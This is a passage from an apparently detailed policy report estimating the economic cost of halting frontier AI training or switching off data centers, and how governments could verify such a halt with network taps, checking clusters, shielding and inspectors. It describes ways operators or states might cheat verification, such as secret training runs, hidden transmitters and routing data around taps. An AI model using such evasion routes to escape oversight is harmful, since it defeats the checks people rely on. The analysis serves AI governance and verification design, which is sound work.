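| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Developing more capable models | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns fall just short of 100%, apparently because they leave out a small amount of customer service that also supplies training data.)

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on development compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use that term for a surge in progress once AI systems do most AI research. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

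### How much compute could change use?

The example is close to what Anthropic has disclosed. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27%, down from at most 38% in 2025. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and the company's internal use, so not all of it is development.

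OpenAI's share may be lower. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. If the other half all went to serving customers, halting training could at most double the compute available to them. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving the whole 64% to customers would raise their share from 19% to 83%, about 4.4 times as much.

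Some of the chips might not be suitable for serving customers cheaply, because a cluster built for training may be in the wrong place or have the wrong mix of memory and processors. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, and it says in its filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity. But as Gan notes, the company also warns in the filing that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

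### What would the extra supply be worth?

To sell 4.4 times as much, companies would have to cut prices. How far depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant and supply grows by a factor of k, the price falls to k^(−1/e) times its old level. Revenue is price times quantity, so

New revenue = old revenue × k^(1 − 1/e)

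Users also gain from the lower price. Adding up their gain as the price falls gives

Users' gain = (new revenue − old revenue) / (e − 1)

When e is 1, revenue does not change and users gain the old revenue times ln(k). The table applies these formulas to $100 of current sales, with k = 4.4.

| Elasticity | Fall in price | New revenue | Users' gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63% | $164 | $128 | $192 |
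| 1 | 77% | $100 | $148 | $148 |
| 0.7 | 88% | $53 | $157 | $110 |

The extra supply creates value even when revenue falls by 47%, because users gain more than companies lose. It also costs little to provide, since the chips would have used electricity for training anyway.

A fall that large could still ruin some companies. Anthropic's sales were running at $6.8 billion a month in October, and it owes an average of about $5.8 billion a month in the first year of its contracts. A 47% fall would cut its sales to $3.6 billion a month, which is less than it owes. Companies in that position would probably leave some chips idle to keep prices up. Users would then gain less, but at first they would be no worse off than before the halt.

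The elasticity is probably a little above 1. Gan cites 2025 work by Demirer and colleagues that found short-run elasticities just above 1 for language-model tokens. At an elasticity of 1.1, revenue would rise by about 14%. The long-run elasticity could be higher, because customers usually respond more to a price cut when they have time to build new products around it.

*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, suggests a much lower elasticity of about 0.06. It found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often more capable, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if every company cut the price of the same models at once. If the elasticity for the whole market were 0.06, a 4.4-fold increase in supply would wipe out nearly all revenue.

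Customers have absorbed large increases before. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). At that average pace, usage rises 4.4-fold about every five months. However, better models caused much of the growth, and OpenRouter may also have taken business from other sellers. During a training halt, companies would have to find buyers for more output from the same models.

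### How late would better models be?

A company that stops all development for a year may not end up a year behind, and one that only reduces its development compute slows by a smaller proportion than the cut. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving that compute reduces the pace to about 71% of what it was.

Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that a company at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. With half the research compute and no growth in the number of chips, it would take 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, the delay falls to 4.1 months, because the company has more chips by the later stages.

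Applying Gan's formula to a cut from 64% to 15% gives a delay of about 9 months with that growth and 19 months without it. Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year falls between the two, but this supports their estimate only modestly because some of the assumptions in Gan's model come from the same group.

Other models give a similar slowdown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

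(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labor unchanged, a cut from 64% to 15% would reduce the pace to about 52% of its previous level, close to the 48% in Gan's model. But AI systems increasingly do the research, and they need chips to run. If all research labor were AI and shrank in proportion to the compute, the pace would fall to 23%. A cap would therefore slow progress more as companies automated more of their research.

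Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and conclude that it must grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the exponential growth rate of compute halved, the growth rate of task length would halve too. Their model excludes a surge in progress driven by software alone, so it is a better guide to the cost of a delay if progress remains steady than if such a surge occurs.

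### Putting a price on the delay

Suppose better models would eventually add $10 billion a month in value, and a halt makes all of them arrive a year late. Whether that gain builds up quickly or slowly, the halt moves the whole path back by twelve months. The total loss is 12 × $10 billion, or $120 billion before discounting. More generally,

Cost of a lasting delay = months of delay × monthly value the models would eventually add

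If researchers catch up, the cost is smaller, because the gap closes.

In the middle case, AI companies and users together get a surplus of about $40 billion a month from today's services. Suppose that without a halt this would double within a year, with half of the increase coming from new models and half from customers finding more uses for existing ones. During a twelve-month training halt, the loss from not having the new models would then grow steadily from nothing to $20 billion a month, averaging $10 billion a month and totaling $120 billion.

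If the gap closes steadily over the year after the restart, the loss in that year is another $120 billion. If it takes two years to close, the loss after the restart is $240 billion.

With a one-year catch-up, the training halt would cost $240 billion in total. A full switch-off of the same length would cost about $678 billion, with companies and users losing about $558 billion while it lasted and roughly $120 billion afterwards. The training halt would cost even less if some of the freed chips served customers. With an elasticity of 1, a 4.4-fold increase in supply would be worth about $22 billion a month to users. If users got a quarter of that benefit for a year, the cost would fall by $67 billion, to about $173 billion.

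| Twelve-month halt, middle case | Training halt | Full switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during the halt | $120 billion | $558 billion |
| Loss while models catch up | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Gain from freed chips | −$67 billion | – |
| Total | $173 billion | $678 billion |

The assumption that half of the growth depends on new models is a guess. OpenAI's flat sales after a disappointing release suggest the share could be higher. If all the growth depended on new models, the training halt would cost $413 billion and the full switch-off $798 billion.

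These figures also assume that new models would bring the kinds of improvements customers already buy. IFP points out that more advanced AI could lead to faster economic growth, new technologies and new cures. For each 1% that the delayed models would eventually add to US output, a one-year delay that is never made up would cost about $320 billion. A 10% gain would put the cost at $3.2 trillion, more than twice the high estimate of what companies and users would lose during a twelve-month switch-off. Discounting reduces these amounts if the gains are many years away.

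A full switch-off would delay those gains at least as long. So if advanced AI turns out to be extremely valuable, both versions become much more expensive, and keeping customers connected saves about the same amount but a smaller share of the total cost.

If a temporary gap in AI research delays a treatment, the deaths it would have prevented in the meantime are a permanent loss. But a drug that takes eight years to develop and test might still arrive on time, because research could catch up before the drug was due.

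Companies' development spending is another guide to the value of development. At least $6.5 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Much of that was probably development, and the company presumably expected to earn more from it than it spent. Gan infers that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue that compute would bring in if it served customers. But part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, and no company would lose its place if all of them stopped together. On the other hand, companies ignore most of the benefits to users. Development spending could therefore be above or below the social value of the models.

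### Stored-up chips and ideas

If only training stopped, companies could still build data centers and think of better methods. When training resumed, they would have more chips than before and a backlog of ideas to test. Gan's model can estimate how much of the lost time the extra chips would recover. Suppose development stops completely at the start of the 18-month surge, while companies' compute keeps doubling every six months.

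| Development stops for | Delay when the surge ends |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 18 months | 8.6 months |

The first new AI models after a twelve-month halt would still be a year late, but progress would then be faster than it would have been at the same stage without the halt. In this model, companies would recover none of the twelve months if they bought no new chips during the halt. AI companies would find it easier to keep building during a training halt than during a full switch-off, because they would still have customers.

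Stored-up ideas would speed things up further. If a plan only delays training runs, researchers can keep testing better methods in small experiments, then apply them all when large runs resume. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these stored-up ideas a "software overhang" and worries that they would cause sudden bursts of progress, and that China or others could steal them during the delay. A cap on all development compute would limit the experiments too.

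AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to expect less catching up after a halt. Impressive new systems attract researchers to the field, so a period without them would slow progress in ways extra chips can't offset. Some researchers might also leave if the halt were long. The estimate of one year to close the gap is therefore plausible but not especially cautious.

Fast catch-up is an economic benefit because users get the delayed value sooner, but it is a serious drawback for a plan intended to gain time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the chips built up under such a deal would dramatically speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. Governments could reduce that danger by keeping a cap on development after the halt, but users would wait longer for better models. Whether the extra time is worth the cost depends on how much it reduces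 the risk.

### Why rivals may have to start with the expensive version

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose a training halt on American companies with almost no preparation. Independent auditors would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees, checking that computing jobs listed as serving customers really were and that no outside firm was doing development for the company. Heavy penalties and protection for whistleblowers would make cheating risky.

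Even at home, the records would need careful checking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the detailed version of the November proposal, suggests a public report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not improving its models. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be reliable under the pressure of a real slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

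If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21% for development. In Gan's model, this would shorten the delay from 9 months to about 7. The extra 6% might be acceptable under a domestic cap. It could be far too much if rivals had agreed to halt all training, because 6% of a million chips is 60,000, easily enough for some frontier training runs.

A halt in the United States alone would not require convincing a rival government, but it could not stay cheap for long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Customers could then switch to better Chinese models, and American companies would start to lose sales. Parrack (2026) is less worried in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage would help American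 companies speed up again, but it would not by itself keep customers who wanted a better model in the meantime.

An international halt could last longer, but each government would need proof that held up even if another government tried to deceive it. American auditors can rely on courts and company whistleblowers at home, but not in a Chinese data center whose owner had the state's help in deceiving them. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that, without preparation, each country might temporarily have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville) likewise expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers until verification tools allowed them to reopen.

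Stopping only training is thus the cheapest kind of international halt, but it needs the most verification on its first day. If the verification equipment is ready, governments can go straight to a training halt. If not, they may have to begin with a full switch-off until it is, and in the middle case each month of waiting would cost companies and users at least $40 billion in lost services.

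## How long would the compute stay off?

The range of six to eighteen months is an assumption that needs testing, since no published schedule supports it. The nearest published figure covers only the equipment. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the verification technology in Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. If governments switched everything off before engineers finished that work, they could wait more than a year to reopen the first data center. To keep the shutdown to six months, they would probably have to build and test the equipment beforehand.

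### Why published estimates differ

In July 2025, Ben Harack of Oxford and many coauthors concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute. They thought this would become possible "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort, and they assumed five years in their summary table. Engineers would have to build single-purpose monitoring devices and install them in data centers. Rival governments would also need a data center that both had thoroughly checked, where they could analyze each other's records without seeing the secrets in them.

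That estimate is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that companies can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so the small sites need checking too. Two others are that algorithms improve quickly and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Governments could probably verify a halt sooner if it covered only large commercial data centers.

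Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about their draft treaty, which they believe would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. It depends less on new equipment. Governments would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, supplier records, power monitoring, inspections on demand, whistleblowers and national intelligence, and gather them in monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory. The proposal also sets out stages for moving from present conditions to the full agreement, so the treaty could start small.

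How long verification takes to set up also depends on how strict the rules are. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would reach the upper limit in about three days. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers checks on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. To catch a three-day run, inspectors would have to account for much more of a data center's time, so a stricter rule would probably require better equipment and a longer wait.

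Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to judge how ready six kinds of checks were:

| Type of check | What it involves | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Little preparation needed |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already in use for other treaties |
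| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips | Possible to add to existing chips after more research |
| Power and other sensors | Devices measure how hard chips are working | Possible to add to existing chips after more research |
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Unsolved security problems, and some chips may need replacing |

The checks that depend on people are available soonest, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

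Two projects from 2026 have made some of that progress. Besides its one-rack pilot, Amodo is working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a machine's memory has been wiped. At Lucid Computing's test site, the team that attacks the equipment controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The pilots should shorten the design work, but they provide little evidence of how the equipment would perform across a thousand racks or whether a rival government would trust it.

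### Agreeing rules and counting chips

Negotiations that finish before the machines stop don't add to the time the compute is off, but they could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over medium-range missiles in 1981 and did not sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty until December 1987. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review of the scenario, calls the time that nuclear deals took "grounds for concern." It suggests leaving Plan A's proposed limit on robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, because disputes over it could delay everything else.

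In a crisis, governments might shut down data centers first and negotiate afterwards. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes this in a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His group has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centers until they understood what was going on. They would then have to write the detailed rules during the shutdown.

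Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet officials did during the Second World War. Engineers could then start work before every rule was final, but they could not finish without knowing what the equipment has to verify. Verifying that a data center does only inference may take different equipment from verifying that a training run uses approved code. Amodo is already asking companies and governments which claims matter most.

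Counting chips can begin on the first day. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers owned by big companies, so inspectors would have relatively few places to visit. They could count the chips and confirm the shutdown on the same visits. As a rough comparison, inspectors under the INF Treaty began checking the declared missile sites in July 1988 and finished in 60 days.

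The count could take longer if a government does not know where its own chips are. Kokotajlo's example is China, where smugglers have brought in American chips despite export controls. Chinese officials might honestly be unable to account for them, and American officials might suspect a secret project. He thinks such a disagreement could prevent a deal even if both sides wanted one.

Plan A would also move chips to licensed data centers that the other side can audit, and the draft treaty has a similar rule. Moving every chip would add months to the halt, because the new buildings would need enough spare power and cooling. Governments could avoid most of this delay by licensing the large data centers where the chips already are and moving only the chips scattered elsewhere.

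### Making, testing and installing the equipment

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic design for verification. The design resembles compute accounting. A separate cluster would check the owner's records, with tight limits on what information could leave that cluster.

The participants thought engineers could build useful small demonstrations from parts already on sale. Network taps could use either smart network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or programmable chips called FPGAs, which offer better security. Manufacturers would need to make far more devices for a restart than for a demonstration. The field is also short of people and money, but a halt would ease both shortages by leaving many hardware engineers idle and giving governments a strong reason to pay them. Unless governments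 exempted a small cluster for them, those engineers would have to write a lot of software without the leading coding agents.

Both sides then have to test the equipment together, since neither would trust a device that only the other had examined. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out methods of measuring each other's nuclear explosions, and carried out two tests in August and September 1988. That took about nine months even though both countries had experienced nuclear scientists. China has essentially no community of researchers working on AI verification for treaties, according to *All hands on deck*, so a joint test might start with a shortage of Chinese experts.

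Governments could train inspectors while factories made the equipment. For the INF Treaty, the US government created an inspection agency in January 1988 and sent out its first inspectors that July. Inspectors of AI computing would need more technical knowledge, but governments could recruit data center staff who were idle during the halt.

Installation could be quick at any one site if enough people were available. Suppose a team of technicians and inspectors can equip four racks a day. One team would need 250 days for a data center with a thousand racks, while ten teams would need 25. To equip 100 data centers of that size in a year, governments would need about 70 teams working every day, or about 140 to finish in six months.

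### Three possible schedules

The table below combines these steps for three levels of preparation. In the prepared case, governments have drafted the rules, stockpiled the equipment and trained the inspectors before the halt. In the partly prepared case, engineers have a working design but factories have not begun making it in quantity. In the unprepared case, the equipment takes a year to finish, which is the shorter end of the published estimate for Plan A. The other durations are rough guesses informed by the Cold War examples.

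| Months needed | Prepared | Partly prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the detailed rules | 1 | 1 | 4* |
| Count chips and confirm the shutdown | 2* | 3* | 6* |
| Make the first equipment | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Test it together | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Train inspectors | 0 | 4* | 6* |
| Install it at the first sites | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Time until the first restart** | **3** | **6** | **16** |
| Time from first restart to full capacity | 6 | 12 | 12 |
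| **Total time until full capacity** | **9** | **18** | **28** |

(Steps marked * overlap with others and do not add to the total.)

Preparation shortens the pause mainly by getting the equipment ready sooner. In the unprepared case, doubling the time it takes to train inspectors would not delay the first restart, because they would still be ready before the equipment. If the equipment took two years instead of one, the first restart would come after 28 months.

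### How much a staged restart saves

The totals in the table overstate the loss, because much of the compute is already running before the last data center reopens. If capacity returns at a steady pace, on average half of it is off during the return. The length of a full switch-off that would lose the same amount of computing is therefore

Equivalent months = months fully off + (months of steady return ÷ 2)

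If compute is fully off for six months and then returns steadily over the next twelve, the loss is equivalent to 6 + 12/2 = 12 months of full shutdown, although full capacity returns only after 18 months. By the same formula, the loss is equivalent to six months in the prepared case and 22 in the unprepared case.

Six to eighteen months is a reasonable range if governments have done at least some of the work in advance. Without that preparation, eighteen equivalent months would be optimistic, because the first data centers would have to reopen after a year, four months earlier than in the unprepared case.

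The order in which data centers restart also affects the loss. Suppose half the compute returns in the first three months of a twelve-month restart and the rest over the next nine. The restart then loses the equivalent of 4.5 months of full computing, instead of the 6 lost if compute returns at a steady rate. If the first half takes nine months and the second half three, the loss is 7.5 months. Starting with the largest data centers would therefore reduce the loss, provided they did not take much longer to verify.

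Equivalent months measure lost computing, so two pauses with the same number of equivalent months can lose slightly different amounts of revenue. If sales would have doubled every year, six months fully off followed by a twelve-month return would lose about 4% more revenue than twelve months fully off, because more of the loss would come later, when sales would have been higher.

A data center might not have to restart all at once either. Taps on its external connections are the easiest to build because those links carry relatively little data, as nacicankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). Taps on the much faster links between chips would probably have to be phased in. Inspectors could reopen one part of a building while technicians worked on the next, but would need to keep the two parts separate.

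Governments could also reopen some sites before the technical equipment is ready if they accept cruder checks, such as permanent inspectors and slow connections between groups of chips. If they reopened 30% of the compute this way after three months in the unprepared case, then equipped the idle data centers first, the loss would fall from 22 equivalent months to about 15. Many services would return a year earlier, but each side would have to accept more intrusion and more doubt about what the other's chips were doing.

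### Secrets, failed tests and preparation

Early delays add the most to the loss. A month's delay before the first restart adds a full equivalent month, while an extra month during a steady return adds only half. If the joint test in the partly prepared case took nine months, as the 1988 nuclear experiment did, the loss would rise from 12 equivalent months to 19. A serious flaw in the device could cause a similar delay, because engineers would have to redesign it and both sides would have to test it again.

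Disputes over secrets could also delay the first restart. Participants in the Berkeley workshop saw moving confidential information into a secure verification facility as a key challenge, and worried that the equipment could give a rival's spies a new way in. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team that wrote the scenario, predicts that AI companies will resist rules that expose their methods, and acknowledges that the companies might have a legal claim to compensation. A lawsuit or a refusal to admit inspectors could keep a company's machines off after the equipment was ready.

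Plan A would have companies publish their training code and algorithms, which is more openness than a restart requires. An agreement that initially allowed only inference could postpone the dispute over publication. Inspectors would still need evidence about the models and what the chips were doing, but companies would not have to publish their training methods before restoring service to customers.

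Building more data centers during the halt would make verification harder. To rule out a secret project using 10,000 chips, governments would have to account for 99% of the world's chips if there were one million, and 99.75% if there were four million. New data centers could be built with the monitoring devices, avoiding a later retrofit, but they would compete with existing sites for scarce parts and trained inspectors.

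Adding more countries could also delay the restart. Kokotajlo expects the United States and China to bring most other major countries into Plan A over a year or two. If every data center had to stay off until all of them joined, even a well-prepared halt could last longer than eighteen months. The two governments could avoid this by restarting their own sites first and applying the same rules to other countries as they joined.

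A long halt might also collapse before verification is ready. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a coauthor's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. At a constant rate, that implies about a 10% chance within eighteen months. The risk would probably be higher during a full switch-off, because companies and customers would be losing so much. The machines might then come back on early, without the checks the halt was meant to make time for.

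Most of the work that would shorten a halt can be done before it starts. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint tests would be especially useful, since they are hard to rush and neither country can complete them alone. Governments could also register chips, train inspectors and order parts that take a long time to make.

If companies went further and installed tested equipment before a halt, any full switch-off might last only days or weeks. Based on the estimate of one to two years, Plan A's technology could be ready between July 2027 and July 2028 if the work has enough money and people. In a crisis before then, governments would probably have to choose between cruder checks and a much longer halt.

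## What would transparent infrastructure cost to build?

Transparent infrastructure means data centers built or refitted so that outsiders can verify what the chips are doing. Refitting the world's AI data centers would probably cost around $32 billion, a little under 3% of what the data centers cost. The checks might cost another $18 billion a year, mostly because inference runs more slowly when a verifier has to be able to repeat it exactly. Published estimates are lower, but they mainly cover the price of parts.

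### Following one request through the equipment

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design in which a network tap copies traffic but sends the verifier only a hash, a short string of digits computed from the data. Anyone who has the original data can compute the same hash, but the verifier can't work backwards from the hash to the data unless the data are predictable enough to guess.

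Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request enters a group of racks through a tap, and the answer leaves through the same tap. The tap sends the verifier hashes of both. The data center's operator also sees everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaking out. The operator keeps the original traffic and a log of which job each set of hashes belongs to.

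Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a small checking cluster in the same building. The cluster checks that the data produce those hashes, then reruns the job on the model the operator says it used. If the answer matches, the cluster reports only that the sample passed. An operator who can't produce the data fails the check.

Neither side would trust the other's computers with the model weights and customer messages that the checking cluster handles. The design therefore uses three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and releases a result only if all three agree. Ordinary AI chips can do the rerunning under the control of a simpler device that is easier to trust. The device withholds the operator's claimed answer from the chips, so a compromised chip can't just copy it.

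Random sampling keeps the cluster small. If a fraction p of jobs break the rules and the verifier checks n of them at random, then

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might handle 10,000 requests a second, or 864 million a day. If the verifier checked one in 10,000, an operator who slipped in 30,000 forbidden requests that day, three seconds' worth of the cluster's work, would have a 95% chance of being caught.

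The rest of the equipment either gives the verifier other evidence or stops the operator from getting around the taps.

| Measure | What a verifier can conclude | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside connections | Requests and answers match the operator's log | Amount and timing of traffic |
| Taps on storage | Which models and data the chips loaded | When the company saves a new model |
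| Taps between racks | Whether chips are exchanging the corrections used in training | Samples of intermediate calculations |
| Checking cluster | Sampled jobs were what the operator claimed | Weights, code and customers' messages, if it leaks |
| Slow links between racks | Large training runs would take far longer | Almost nothing |
| Shielding and guards | Data is not bypassing the taps | Layout and routines of the site |
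| Inspectors | Chips and wiring match the declared design | Anything inspectors see or take away |

Slowing the links between racks is the simplest measure. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending a one-byte correction for each of a trillion weights would take about 28 hours. Some training methods compress the corrections and exchange them less often, so slow links would hinder a secret training run but not rule it out. Disconnecting the fast cables costs little, but the site can no longer train large models, and the operator may have to rewrite its software to keep each request within one rack.

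### What the parts cost

Most published prices for taps come from Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI who also wrote the *System Overview*. He gives prices per group of 256 GPUs. Each group costs about $12 million, including its share of the building and power supply.

Taps on a data center's outside connections cost very little compared with the data center itself. xAI's Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs and cost about $9.3 billion. Even if its outside traffic were 100 times what Cankaya expects from serving customers, the parts for the taps would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of the data center.

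Parts for taps on the storage network cost $35,000 to $60,000 for each group of 256 GPUs, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the group's cost. Some sites would also have to convert part of that network to a different type of optical fiber, for about $40,000 more.

The links between racks carry too much traffic to record in full. Instead, a glass splitter on each fiber would divert 5% to 10% of the light, and an optical switch would connect one fiber at a time to a processor for sampling. This would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2%, but many short links have too little light to spare, and replacing their optics would add around 1%. Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost between 0.2% and 1.5%.

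Taps are useless if the operator can send data around them. A hidden device could transmit by radio, through a power cable or as ultrasound in a cooling pipe. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and filters on the power cables. It also suggests a glass plate under each rack that would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel. These defenses could limit secret transmissions to a few thousand bits a second, which is too slow for most hidden AI work. The parts for eight racks worth $4 million each would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make suitable power filters to order, largely by hand, so their bulk price is unknown.

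These prices are for sites that only run inference. Training moves far more data between groups of racks, and MIRI estimates that converting the signals at each boundary would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. Governments could therefore restart data centers for inference first and add the more expensive equipment only where companies want to train.

The checking cluster could be as small as three racks, according to the *System Overview*. A rerun may take more compute than the original job because the software has to run on unfamiliar chips. If it takes ten times as much, and all three sets of computers rerun one job in 10,000, checking takes 0.3% of the data center's compute. Three racks would also be 0.3% of a thousand-rack data center. Checking one job in 1,000 would take 3% of the compute.

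The estimate for Plan A is similar. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Worldwide capital spending is almost $1 trillion a year, so that percentage would come to about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The summary gives no breakdown, but the "hardware" figure probably leaves out guards, inspectors and slower inference. Nearly all of these prices come from people who want governments to adopt verification, and no manufacturer has yet quoted a price for a full system.

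### Refit or rebuild?

Verification equipment is cheapest when the owner plans for it from the start. Buying fiber optics that work with taps adds about 0.1% to the cost of a new data center, while replacing incompatible ones later adds about 1%. On a $10 billion project, that is $10 million versus $100 million. Many new sites will have compatible optics anyway, because the industry is moving to that type of fiber for its higher speeds.

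Existing data centers are still worth refitting, because the alternative is to replace working chips or buildings. Cankaya cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has AI chips equal to about 15 million H100s. At $12 million per 256 chips, including the data center, they would cost about $700 billion. He assumes that computing hardware makes up two-thirds of a data center's cost, and the building, power and cooling the rest. Replacing all the chips would then cost about $470 billion, and moving the existing chips into new buildings about $230 billion. Refitting the existing data centers would cost 2.7% of the $700 billion, or $19 billion.

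Rebuilding also takes longer than retrofitting. Phillips Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, or over 5% of its total value. Waiting a year for a new building could therefore cost more than a complete retrofit.

Replacing existing chips would make more sense if verification depended on security features inside them, because engineers can't add those features later. But companies replace most AI chips within several years, so governments could require the features in new chips and rely on taps for the old ones until companies retire them.

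### What the checks cost to run

A rerun must give exactly the same result as the original job, which AI chips don't normally guarantee. They split large sums into pieces and round as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. That order can depend on how many other requests the chips are handling, so the same question may produce slightly different numbers and, eventually, a different word. Software can keep the order constant, but this usually slows the chips down.

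DeepSeek describes the slowdown as minimal, and Thinking Machines, an American AI startup, reports about 5%. Both companies use the technique in training, so the slowdown could be larger for a service that handles millions of unpredictable requests. An operator could instead record the conditions of each job, such as how many requests the chip was handling, and recreate them for the rerun, though Cankaya considers that approach more speculative.

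Operators could make up for a 5% slowdown by adding about 5% more capacity. For data centers worth $1.2 trillion, that would cost $60 billion, or $15 billion a year if the added capacity lasts four years. This is likely to be the largest running cost, and a small error in the slowdown estimate would affect the total more than the price of the taps does.

Some designs also have the operator periodically fill a rack's memory with random data to erase any hidden work. The *System Overview* estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a group of racks, plus hours for any disks inside them. A 30-minute wipe every day would reduce the group's output by 2%. A broken tap could also take working chips offline. By Cankaya's figures, 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 a day, so even a short outage would cost far more than a spare tap.

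The operator must also keep the original traffic in case the verifier asks for it. At full use, Colossus 1 would send out about 6.5 petabytes a day. Most of that traffic is repeated formatting around each word, so it should compress well, and storage would be a small expense.

Guards and inspectors cost more. Keeping 20 of them on duty around the clock takes a staff of about 100. At $200,000 a year each, including overheads, they cost $20 million a year per site, or $2 billion a year for 100 large sites.

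Inspectors may also need to take some racks apart to look for hidden devices, which can destroy the racks. If an operator had modified one rack in ten, the sampling formula gives a 65% chance that taking apart ten random racks would reveal it, at a cost of about $40 million. If the operator had modified only one rack in a hundred, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 for a 95% chance, at a cost of $1.2 billion. Testing only the components most likely to hide something would be cheaper.

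The cost of lost secrecy is harder to estimate. Suppose someone hid a transmitter in the checking cluster that could send out 5,000 bits a second. Stealing a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years, but sending a ten-page description of a training method would take less than a minute. The *System Overview* therefore calls for much stricter shielding around the checking cluster than around the rest of the data center, which is practical because the cluster is so small. If a secret did leak, a rival would gain part of what the owner lost, so society would lose less than the company did.

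### A data center built as a test

No one has yet built a complete verifiable data center. IFP proposes that a consortium of AI companies and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) coordinate building one, probably after a series of smaller pilots. US intelligence agencies would help look for ways to cheat it.

The consortium would first provide hardware for engineers to experiment on and break. IFP says a single advanced rack can cost more than $3 million and a good prototype cluster might cost tens of millions. Teams could then compete on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for breaking the rules undetected and for proving that another team had done so.

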